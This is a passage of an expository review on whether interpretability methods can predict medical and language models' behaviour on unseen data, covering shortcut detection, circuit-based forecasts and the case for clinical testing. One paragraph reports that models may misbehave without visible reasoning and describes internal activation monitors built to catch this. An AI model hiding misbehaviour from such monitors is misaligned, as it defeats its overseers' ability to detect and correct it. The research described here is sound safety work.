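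They used a classifier instead of a person, training it to predict from an explanation whether a model relied on a shortcut. For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe, or noise across the whole image), they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations of the remaining 30 of each. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing would score 0.5.

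The idea comes from information theory. If *P* and *Q* are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of model, a good enough classifier has an average loss, in bits, of about

$$\ell\approx 1-D_{JS}(P,Q)$$

where the Jensen–Shannon divergence *D*<sub>JS</sub> is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy because their classifiers were rarely good enough for this approximation to hold.

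They used two collections of computer-generated shapes, one flat and one three-dimensional. The ranges below cover the three signals.

| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Training-example rankings | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concept extraction | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

For the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on images that lacked the signal and belonged to a class unrelated to it. A person looking at those heat maps would see nothing obviously wrong.

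This is compatible with the user study, because a heat map can contain information that people can't read. The result is less helpful to a developer checking a single model, because the classifier learned from 140 models that the researchers had deliberately trained with or without one particular signal. A developer who doesn't suspect that signal can't assemble such a collection. The classifier may also have detected some side effect of training on altered images, and the shapes are far simpler than X-rays.

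### Automated searches for shortcuts

Some methods are meant to reduce the need for a person to suspect the right feature. One, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), groups heat maps from many images into clusters, each of which may correspond to a different strategy the model has learned. Delzer and Bender tested it in a comparison of methods for removing shortcuts. They deliberately made the conditions hard, using little data and a shortcut that almost always agreed with the label in both the training and validation sets.

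Correction methods that used explanations generally did better than those that did not. The most consistent one uses an explainer to generate altered images that would change the model's answer, and adds these to the training data. But most of the methods require labels showing which images contain the shortcut. SpRAy, which was meant to supply those labels, struggled when the features were complex or when very few images broke the pattern. The validation set also had too few of these images to choose reliably between corrected models, so a developer might remove a shortcut and be unable to tell from the validation data whether the removal had worked.

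Another approach uses a language model to judge which features might be shortcuts. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies it to pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat with a chest drain. The drain shows up clearly on X-rays, so a classifier can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. The researchers broke an X-ray model's activations into 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated patients with pneumothorax from those without. They then asked a language model to score how spurious each one was, without giving it any labels for drains. In one version they asked about tubes, drains, catheters and lines, and in the other they asked only whether the feature marked a cue that was not itself evidence of the disease.

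Asking the more general question partly meets the objection from Adebayo and colleagues, because nobody has to think of drains in advance. The medical knowledge must then come from the language model, which has to recognise each feature and correctly classify it as a sign of the disease or not.

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) searches a model's weights for spurious correlations and names them, without needing examples that break the correlation. It reports finding them in models for images, text and medicine, and the correlations persisted when the researchers then trained the whole model. For text models, Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar earlier experiment in which how well attribution methods worked depended on the task, the signal and the data set. The tests of whether a language model's reasoning mentions a hint also begin with a cue that the researchers chose, so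 they too provide little evidence about cues that nobody suspects.

### Finding a shortcut and failing to find one

Suppose a heat map leads a developer to suspect that a model relies on a hospital tag. The developer adds the tag to untagged hand X-rays and gets a spurious score of 0.85. This score supports the forecast that if a hospital prints the tag on every image, and the images otherwise resemble those tested, the model will label as "pre-puberty" about 85% of the children it would have placed in another group without the tag. The developer needed the test because heat maps of normal networks also highlight tags.

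A clean heat map supports much less. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30% of models like this one rely on some shortcut, and that people who look through heat maps without a warning catch 20% of those models and wrongly flag 10% of the sound ones. If they find nothing, the probability that the model relies on a shortcut is

$$\frac{0.30\times0.80}{0.30\times0.80+0.70\times0.90}\approx 28\%$$

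which is barely lower than before they looked. If they do flag something, the probability rises to 46%, and the developer can then test the feature they flagged. A clean result would be valuable if the inspection were more sensitive. If it caught 95% of shortcuts, the probability after a clean result would fall to about 2%. The experiments with planted shortcuts give little reason to expect that sensitivity for features nobody suspects.

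A direct test for one shortcut can be very sensitive, but a negative result applies only to that shortcut. The "normal" networks in the study by Adebayo and colleagues were normal only with respect to the tag, the stripes and the blur. The researchers did not establish that the networks were free of shortcuts already present in the original X-rays.

Medical researchers sometimes read too much into heat maps that show no shortcut. *"KAIZEN" method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* cites DeGrave and colleagues for the view that external data alone are not enough to evaluate a model, then describes its own model's interpretability as "verified" by heat maps showing that the model responded to hazy patches and nodules in the lungs. These maps are some evidence about the images examined, but they do not rule out a shortcut that they failed to show. *Multi-centre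 benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* interprets its heat maps more cautiously. They consistently highlighted clinically relevant regions, but the more detailed ones also highlighted monitor wires, tubes and annotations, which the paper describes as "possibly" shortcuts.

Finding one shortcut does not make the others easy to find, even in a readable model. Researchers on the pneumonia project of the 1990s discovered the asthma rule and abandoned their most accurate models because of it. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk of death, which had gone unnoticed in the original project. They suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier or more aggressive care.

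## Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs from a model's internal mechanisms

Searching for shortcuts usually starts with a suspicion about a particular feature. A more general approach uses a network's internal activity on familiar data to predict how it will behave on data of another kind. Several of these predictions have done much better than chance, but they support two different sorts of claim. Some studies compare many trained models and find that those with a certain internal property tend to do better on other kinds of data. Others predict which of a single model's answers will be right. A tendency across many models helps a hospital choose between candidates, but it is weaker evidence about how the chosen model will behave.

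### Two rules that fit the same data

For *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, researchers trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to classify strings of brackets, using data designed to fit two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. The string "(())" passes both rules and "(()" fails both. The string "))((" passes only the counting rule, and the researchers kept strings like it out of the training and validation data.

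All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on validation data. The researchers then gave them 1,000 strings that passed only the counting rule. Sixty-six models accepted every string, so they were following the counting rule, and 28 rejected at least 90%, nearly matching the nesting rule, which rejects them all. Another 18 judged these strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have used that rule on the validation strings, because it would have got about a quarter of them wrong. Like the invented classifier C, these models computed their answers differently once the data changed, and no one could have predicted this from their validation scores. The researchers suspect the first-bracket rule was left over from an early stage of training.

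To forecast which rule a model would follow, the researchers looked at its attention heads, the components that produce attention patterns. Let *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to position *j*, and let *a*(*j*) be the attention that a head gives to that position when it reaches the end of the string. The researchers called a head hierarchical if, on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings, some threshold *t* separated the positions that break the nesting rule from those that don't:

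$$a(j)\ge t \iff o(j)<c(j)\qquad\text{or}\qquad a(j)\ge t \iff o(j)\ge c(j)$$

They predicted that a model with at least one hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. However, 32% of the models that rejected more than half had no hierarchical head, so checking for one would have missed them. The 96% figure also somewhat overstates how well the method predicts behaviour, because two-layer models tended towards nesting anyway.

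A developer who knows a model's training settings may not need to look inside it to predict its behaviour. For models held out at random, the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) predicted which rule a model followed with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the hierarchical heads. When the researchers instead held out every model that shared a particular depth and weight decay, the settings were almost useless (0.54), while the heads still had some predictive value (0.73). Internal evidence was most helpful when there was no record of similarly trained models.

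The second experiment used 79 larger models that differed essentially only in their random seeds, so their settings could not have explained any differences between them. The models turned statements into questions, such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" In the training data, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. But for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

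Here the sign was an attention head that gave more than 20% of its attention to the main auxiliary on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Fifty-nine of the 79 models had one. The reported precision (0.76) and recall (0.85) imply that about 45 of these 59 models favoured the grammatical rule on unfamiliar sentences, compared with about 8 of the other 20. Models with such a head were therefore more likely to favour the rule, but checking for one improves the forecast only slightly. Predictions based on the heads would have been right for about 57 of the 79 models, compared with about 53 if every model had been predicted to follow the grammatical rule.

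In both experiments the researchers knew which rules the models might have learned and could look for a pattern that distinguished those rules, but nobody has a list of candidate rules for a chest X-ray classifier.

### Causal faithfulness and predictive value

Researchers usually test an account of a network's internals by intervening on them. The account is causally faithful if changing the component it describes changes the output as the account predicts. A component can help predict the output without causing it, just as a barometer helps predict the weather.

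In the bracket experiment, the researchers made every head spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions, which removed any hierarchical pattern. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but the effect on unfamiliar strings depended on the type of head. "Violation-detecting" heads always attend to positions that break the nesting rule, while "sign-matching" heads do so only if the string's last position breaks it, and otherwise attend to the other positions. Flattening the attention made models with violation-detecting heads less likely to follow the rule and models with sign-matching heads more likely to, although models with sign-matching heads were already more likely to follow it before the change.

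This surprising result depends on classifying the heads by what they did on the unfamiliar strings. A forecaster can classify them only by what they do on familiar strings, and under that classification flattening tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. The two classifications differ partly because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured rule-breaking positions on unfamiliar ones. The question-formation models are a clearer example of prediction without causation, because disabling their predictive heads made almost no difference.

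In the bracket experiment, the effect of flattening attention on familiar strings had a correlation of only 0.24 across models with its effect on unfamiliar ones. The researchers suggest that the networks contain backup mechanisms that compensate for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable elsewhere. If so, a circuit found on familiar data may omit components that appear unimportant there but are essential in deployment.

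The researchers defend prediction without causal faithfulness by appealing to instrumentalism, the view that a scientific theory must predict observations but need not describe what produces them. They note that geneticists also learn from correlations, such as the one between red hair and tolerance of painkillers. But without causal faithfulness, there is one less reason to expect a prediction to hold in new circumstances. Someone has to check each predictive correlation on other models, because a new architecture or training method could break it.

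### Counterfactual simulation, step by step

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, argue that causal components are the most reliable predictors. Their method uses causal abstraction, which tests whether a simple causal model with a few variables correctly summarises what a network does on a task.

One task is to find the name that appears only once in a passage. For the prompt "Then, Anna and Ben were working at the office. Ben decided to give a book to", the right answer is Anna. In the simple causal model, the network first determines whether the unrepeated name came first or second, then outputs the name in that position. The position is the causal model's only intermediate variable, and its value here is "first".

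Researchers test such a model with interchange interventions. They run the network on one prompt, the base, but overwrite the activations that are supposed to hold the variable with those from another prompt, the source. Suppose the base is "Then, Carla and David were working at the school. Carla decided to give a pen to", for which the right answer is David. If the researchers copy in the value "first" from the prompt about Anna and Ben, the network should now output "Carla". An output of "Anna" would mean that they had copied the name itself, and an output of "David" would mean that they had missed the variable. The new activations are

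$$r_{\text{new}}=(I-Q^{\top}Q)\,r_{\text{base}}+Q^{\top}Q\,r_{\text{source}}$$

where the matrix *Q* picks out the directions in which the network stores the variable. The first term keeps everything else about the base prompt, and the second supplies the variable's value from the source.

Counterfactual simulation uses these swaps to predict whether the network will answer a new prompt correctly:

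1. Collect prompts in a familiar format that the network answers correctly.
2. Learn *Q* from pairs of these prompts, adjusting it until the swaps change the outputs as the causal model predicts. For the name task, Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs and found the position variable in layers 9 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta.
3. Run the network on a new prompt, for example one with Chinese names, and save its activations.
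4. Copy the position variable from the new prompt into runs on several of the familiar prompts.
5. Calculate how often these runs output the name in the expected position. A high share predicts that the network's answer to the new prompt is right.

If the network is still using the same mechanism, the copied activations should work in any familiar prompt. If they don't, the network probably produced its answer to the new prompt in some other way. The method therefore tests, one input at a time, whether the network's computation is stable.

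Huang and colleagues allow the expected position in step 5 to come from either the new prompt or the network's answer to it. Reading it from the prompt requires knowing the right answer, and anyone who knows that could check the network's output directly. A forecaster who doesn't know the right answer has to infer the position from the network's answer, so the method could miss a case in which the network computes the wrong position and gives the answer that matches it.

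### Comparison with confidence scores

A simpler way to predict whether an answer is right is to use the probability the network gave it. Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches on five tasks, each with two kinds of shift that left the right answers unchanged. In each test set, half of the network's answers were wrong. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten shifted settings. The table gives AUCs for six of them, using the best of several confidence scores for each.

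| Task | Change to the prompts | Network's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the unrepeated name | Chinese names | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Say whether a price is within a range | Different currency symbol | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Name a city's country | Labels in another language | 90%, 86% | 0.908 | 0.939 |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Extra, distracting option | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.810 |
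| Pretend not to know the Harry Potter books | Reworded request | 97%, 92% | 0.739 | 0.772 |
| Pretend not to know the Harry Potter books | Longer passages | 97%, 96% | 0.931 | 0.860 |

The method gave no advantage on the longer Harry Potter passages. It also gave none on exam questions in their ordinary format, where confidence had an AUC of 0.810 and counterfactual simulation 0.785. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the questions range from abstract algebra to international law and share only their multiple-choice format. The causal model covered how the network selects an option, but not how it works out the answer.

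Confidence scores also matched counterfactual simulation when the shift was small. In one version of the city task, the prompt began with two worked examples from a single country. With Vietnamese cities, the network was 89% accurate and both methods had an AUC of about 0.93. With Surinamese cities, the network's accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC of the best confidence score fell to 0.74, but that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93. This is the strongest argument for counterfactual simulation, since a warning signal is most valuable when the network makes more mistakes.

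The results depend on favourable conditions. Earlier research had established at least a partial causal model for each task. The researchers also chose changes irrelevant to the task, so tracking held by design and the experiments did not test it.

Sets of activations that did better on the interchange test were generally better at predicting correct answers. But some activations in early layers passed the test and predicted poorly, probably because the network computed them easily whether or not its final answer was right. This finding and the result on the question-formation heads suggest that causal faithfulness often helps prediction but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

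### Arithmetic in digits and in words

Most tasks have no established causal model, but a developer may know of one format in which a language model does well. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used such a format to study 13 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models solved sums such as "44 + 22" with a median accuracy of 87.4%. When the same sums were written in words, the median fell to 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

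The researchers located the circuit for each format by comparing a sum with its sign-flipped version, such as "44 − 22". They estimated each unit's contribution to the model's preference for its answer to the original sum over its answer to the flipped one:

$$\text{attribution}_i=\big(a_i(x)-a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}$$

Here *a*ᵢ is the unit's activation, *x* is the original sum, *x*′ is the flipped sum, and *M* measures the preference. The method uses the model's own answers, right or wrong, so it needs no answer key. The circuit for each format consisted of the 1% of units with the highest average scores.

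The circuits for digits and for English words had an average overlap of 0.145, so they shared roughly a quarter of their units. Overlap was lower for Spanish (0.078) and lowest for Italian (0.069), and the models' accuracy fell in the same order across the three languages. Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.75 for English, 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian result was not statistically significant. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 13 models, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the English correlation runs from about 0.34 to 0.92.

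Rai and colleagues found that overlap was a poor guide to whether circuits transferred between versions of a task. The arithmetic study does not contradict this finding because it measured a different outcome, namely whether the full model got the sums right.

de Varda and colleagues also made predictions about individual sums by adding up the attributions of the units in the digit circuit. When the total was low, the model almost never answered correctly. When it was high, the model was more likely to be right but still often failed. The measure therefore forecasts failure with more certainty than success, as one would expect if the circuit is usually necessary for a correct answer but the model can still go wrong in other ways, for instance by misreading a number word. Forecasts of failure were also easy to get right here. Anyone who predicted that a typical model would fail every Italian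 sum would have been right 93% of the time.

The researchers compared the circuit measure with answer entropy for one model, Llama-3.1-8B. Answer entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. The table shows how much of the variation in correctness each measure accounted for.

| Language | Circuit measure | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
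| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Entropy, which is computed directly from the model's output probabilities, did about as well as the circuit measure in English and clearly better in the other two languages. The circuit measure still added some information that entropy lacked, and it did at least as well as two classifiers trained to predict correctness from the model's activations on 2,000 labelled sums.

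The reference circuit has to come from problems the model solves. A circuit built from 400 sums written in digits that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong did not predict correctness in other formats. A developer without labels therefore needs some other reason to believe the model does well in the reference format.

### Ranking image classifiers by their circuits

The language-model methods need the new prompts to predict individual answers. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) aimed to rank image classifiers without data from the setting where they would be deployed. They built 48 models from four architectures, four training methods and three ways of limiting overfitting. Their main data set, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. They trained each model on three of these styles and tested it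 on the fourth.

For each model, the researchers extracted a circuit for every class in every training style, such as one for dogs in photographs and another for dogs in paintings. They then measured the similarity of pairs of circuits on a scale from 0 to 1, based on their nodes and connections. If *S*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between the circuit for class *i* in one style and the circuit for class *j* in another, and there are *c* classes, the circuit alignment score is

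$$\mathrm{CAS}=\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}S_{ii}-\frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}S_{ij}$$

The first term is high if the model recognises a dog in much the same way in photographs and paintings. The second is high if it uses similar circuits for dogs and horses. If the averages were 0.8 and 0.3, the score would be 0.5.

The alignment score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the held-out style, averaged over the four choices of that style. Ordinary validation accuracy on the training styles had a rank correlation of 0.73. If scores and accuracies are roughly normally distributed, then of two randomly chosen models, the one with the higher alignment score would be more accurate on the held-out style about 85% of the time, and the one with the higher validation accuracy about 77% of the time. The alignment score also had the higher correlation on two larger data sets, at 0.82 compared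 with 0.68 and 0.79 compared with 0.62.

Some of the correlation could reflect differences in architecture or training method, which a developer knows without extracting circuits. The correlation stayed above 0.9 among models with the same architecture and was at least 0.89 among models with the same training method, so neither factor alone explains it. However, the researchers did not compare the score with a forecast based on both factors together. On randomly held-out bracket models, that kind of forecast outperformed one based on attention heads.

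### The monotonicity assumption

Banerjee and colleagues support the score with a theorem about sampling. They treat styles of image as random draws from a larger population of styles. Suppose one model's average score over that population exceeds another's by *m*, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of σ from style to style. If researchers estimate both averages from *M* styles, the probability that they put the models in the wrong order is at most

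$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M\,m^2}$$

For example, if *m* and σ were equal, the bound would be 33% with three styles and 5% with 20.

The theorem concerns only whether researchers have ranked the models correctly by alignment score. To conclude that the models are also ranked correctly by accuracy, Banerjee and colleagues assume monotonicity, meaning that a model with higher average accuracy across styles always has a higher average alignment score. They do not prove this assumption, only that a model with perfect accuracy in every style must have circuits that stay similar across styles and distinct between classes. For models that make mistakes, the evidence is a correlation of 0.88 among the 48 models in their experiments. This is a strong tendency, but the assumption requires the two rankings to agree for every pair of models.

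The score was much weaker when the researchers used only one source style, with rank correlations of about 0.39 to 0.52. That corresponds to picking the better of two models about 63% to 68% of the time. With only one style, the score can't include a comparison across styles, so it measures only how distinct the classes' circuits are from one another. This limitation applies to classifiers A and C from the X-ray example, because their developers had images from only one type of scanner. A developer with images from several hospitals could use the score, but could also hold out one hospital's images and measure the model's accuracy on them.

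### Choosing between models and judging one

*Inside-Out*, a study of vision transformers (transformers that process images) presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2026, separates the problem of choosing the best of several models before deployment from that of monitoring a model afterwards as the data change. It uses a measure called Dependency Depth Bias for the first and one called the Circuit Shift Score for the second. Both use circuits and unlabelled data from the new source. The study reports that, on average, the correlation with actual performance was 11.0% better than that of existing measures for Dependency Depth Bias and 45.3% better for the Circuit Shift Score.

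Banerjee and colleagues included both measures in their comparison, and their results show that a good ranking does not guarantee a good estimate of accuracy. On PACS, the Circuit Shift Score had a rank correlation of 0.98 with true accuracy, and its estimates were off by 2.1 percentage points on average. On DomainNet, a much larger collection with 345 classes, the correlation was still 0.70, but the average error was 10 percentage points.

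A hospital that has already chosen its model faces the same difficulty. It can't turn an alignment score of 0.65 into a forecast without data from other models whose scores and accuracies in similar new settings are known. Suppose, for illustration, that the accuracy of comparable models at new hospitals has a standard deviation of eight percentage points. If the correlation between score and accuracy is 0.88, a forecast for one model would have a margin of error of about seven or eight points either way. With a correlation of 0.45, which is in the range found for one source style, the margin would be about 14 points. Both figures assume that the next hospital resembles those used to establish the relationship.

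The benefit is easier to see when choosing between models, but it may be small. In one test with cartoons as the unseen style, a developer who tried models in order of alignment score would have reached the best one within the first five, compared with seven if they had gone by validation accuracy.

The methods differ in what they need:

| Method | What it forecasts | Data from the new source | What else it needs |
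|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical attention heads | Which of two rules a model will follow | None | Knowledge of the candidate rules, and other models to confirm the link |
| Circuit alignment score | Which models will do better | None | Labelled data from several sources, and other models to compare |
| Dependency Depth Bias | Which model to choose | Unlabelled inputs | Other models to compare |
| Circuit Shift Score | How one model's performance changes as the data shift | Unlabelled inputs | According to Banerjee and colleagues, validation data that cover such shifts |
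| Counterfactual simulation | Whether a particular answer is right | The input itself | A causal model of the task |
| Digit-circuit measure | Whether a particular answer is right | The input itself | A format in which the model does well |

The evidence for the two methods that need nothing from the new source comes from patterns across many models. The methods that follow one model, or judge its individual answers, need the new inputs. So none of these methods gives a hospital a well-supported accuracy figure for its own model before the hospital has collected any images.

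### A public test, and a change of priorities

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict how particular language models will behave. Each item consists of a model, an olympiad-level mathematics problem that the model solves correctly, and a way of changing the problem. Entrants predict whether the model will fail on most of the changed versions. For one problem about a triangle, a short program calculates the right answer for any suitable side lengths, so the organisers can generate as many versions as they need and check the model's answers.

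The organisers tested two simple methods on one eight-billion-parameter model. A classifier using the model's activations at the end of the problem was right 58% of the time, and one using signs of confidence while the model reasoned was right 69%, against 50% for guessing. Both figures are rough, because they varied by about 7.5 and 10 percentage points respectively in cross-validation. They suggest that a high score will take more than a basic reading of the model's activations.

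A winning entry would not necessarily show that understanding mechanisms helps, because the competition's rules also allow entrants to use output probabilities and other external signals. The private test has 30 unpublished problems, but every type of model in it also appears in the public data. The competition therefore measures how well methods transfer to new problems and is less informative about new models. Štefánik and colleagues scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026 and a workshop for later that month.

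Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, where the interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. The team now gives more weight to work that it expects to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

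One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of its misbehaviour. The team is therefore developing monitors that inspect a model's internal activations while it works. Like counterfactual simulation, these monitors examine the model on the inputs it actually receives, so they can detect problems in deployment that nobody predicted from validation data. The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's later behaviour, which would require the more difficult kind of forecast.

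## Testing as a substitute for explanation, and its limits

A performance test gives a hospital an accuracy figure with a known margin of error. Research on models' internals has not yet produced such a figure. Some philosophers, lawyers and doctors have concluded that medicine should rely on testing and stop requiring explanations. Testing has the better record for numerical forecasts, but the margin of error applies only to cases like those tested.

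### The case for testing

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential version of the argument in 2019. According to *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023), London argues that medicine and deep learning both produce tools that work before anyone knows why, and that causal accounts of such tools are often misleading. He would therefore judge machine-learning models as doctors judge other interventions, preferably in randomised trials, which assign patients by chance to receive the intervention or not.

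Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. A convincing theory can also support a harmful practice. For a long time, surgeons removed as much of the breast as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning. Clinical trials later showed they were wrong.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also advocate rigorous validation and warn against making explainability a requirement for clinical use. Mayo (2022), in *The AI/ML Wars*, quotes their comparison with paracetamol, which many randomised trials have established is safe and effective, although researchers have competing accounts of how it works. Ghassemi et al. want developers to test AI systems in as many different populations as possible.

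Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, object to post hoc explanations, mainly those from surrogate models. A surrogate's reasons may differ from those of the model it imitates, so users may gain only "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the model works. Two almost identical images can also receive very different explanations. Babic and colleagues want regulators to examine how a device performs when its intended users operate it, and to put more weight on clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices.

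Their objection is strongest against unchecked explanations. A developer who follows up a heat map by adding the suspected tag to other X-rays gets only a hypothesis from the map, and the evidence for it comes from the experiment. Babic and colleagues accept this kind of use, saying that researchers may find approximate explanations helpful for generating hypotheses to test.

### Readable models, and other replies

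The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also distrusts post hoc explanations, but wants developers to replace black boxes with models that people can read. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) quotes her argument that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, which would then be unnecessary. A short explanation of a complex model must therefore leave something out, but what remains can still be true. For example, "The answer changes when the tag changes" may accurately describe a network with millions of weights.

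Rudin has proposed that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. Mayo points out that the proposal needs an account of how developers would show equal performance, so it still requires tests. Babic and colleagues add that readable models may be less accurate on images and genetic data. They would accept lower accuracy in some cases, such as allocating scarce dialysis machines, because fairness may require rules that everyone can inspect in advance. Grote favours a compromise in which developers build readable components into deep networks, such as a mammogram network that incorporates how radiologists reason from earlier cases.

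Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations mainly for their effect on the people who use a model. In one study they cite, radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the AI system came with heat maps than without them. The maps helped them follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. This is a good reason to provide heat maps for that task, but the evidence comes from a test of how those radiologists performed with the system, and it does not establish how the model would behave on another hospital's images.

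Another defence of explanations concerns what doctors owe their patients. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, discusses an AI system that recommends a double mastectomy. Good test results may justify the doctor in believing the recommendation is sound. But if the doctor and patient are supposed to decide together, Holm argues, the patient also needs to know why the system ranks this treatment above the others. That argument could succeed even if explanations didn't help predict how a model will behave.

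Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that the choice between explanation and validation is a false dichotomy. They agree that explanations cannot replace evidence of effectiveness. However, trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from ordinary patients. Explanations could help developers discard clinically implausible models before a trial begins, or choose which patient characteristics to balance between the trial's groups. An explanation has to meet a much lower standard for this use than it does to support a safety claim. A developer has reason to cancel the trial if an explanation shows that the model relies on hospital tags, but still has to run it if nothing suspicious turns up.

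### Severe tests

Mayo takes no side in the debate and applies the same standard, severe testing, to explanations and performance tests. A claim passes a severe test if it survives a check that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. If a method had no chance of revealing that a model was biased, its failure to find bias is not evidence that the model is fair. Mayo quotes the philosopher David Watson's complaint that explanation methods usually come without expected error rates, which makes it impossible to test their explanations severely.

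A test on 1,000 images from one type of scanner can be a severe test of the claim that a model is accurate on that scanner, but not of the claim that it works on other scanners. Classifier C, which labels every image from an unfamiliar scanner "healthy", would pass the test as easily as a sound model.

The severity of a test also depends on how developers report the results. When ten of the 1,000 images came from a new scanner, the overall accuracy figure barely distinguished C from a sound model. But if the developer reports those ten images separately, the same data provide a severe test. C misses all five ill patients among them, while a model that correctly classifies 95% of ill patients would miss all five only about once in three million such tests.

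### What an error-free test supports

Suppose a model makes no errors on 300 cases chosen at random from a hospital's patients. If its true error rate is ε, the probability of this result is (1 − ε)³⁰⁰. To find the highest error rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, set that probability to 5%:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

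The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The test was severe in Mayo's sense, because a model with an error rate of 1% or more would have had at least a 95% chance of making at least one error in 300 cases. For *n* cases without an error, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that the error rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such cases.

This calculation does not depend on how the model works. It holds even for a model that relies on a shortcut, because a shortcut that gave the right answer for 300 randomly chosen patients will usually do so for others from the same source. This is a considerable advantage over explanations, which must be faithful and complete to support a similar claim.

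The bound is much weaker for small groups. If 15 of the 300 patients had their X-rays taken on a portable machine, the test rules out only error rates above about 18% for portable X-rays. The bound also does not apply to a different population. Suppose a fifth of the images at a second hospital come from a scanner absent from the test, and the rest resemble the tested cases. The model might get every image from the new scanner wrong, so the test guarantees only that its overall error rate is below 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 21%. To justify a lower figure, the hospital needs to test the model on images from the new scanner or have good evidence that the change of scanner does not affect the features the model uses.

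### The Swedish mammography trial

The best medical evidence for testing without explanation comes from a Swedish trial reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find cancers.

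| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening (95% confidence interval) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |

Interval cancers are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The trial's main aim was to show that AI did not increase their rate by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met this aim but did not establish a reduction. The share of cancers detected differed by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.031).

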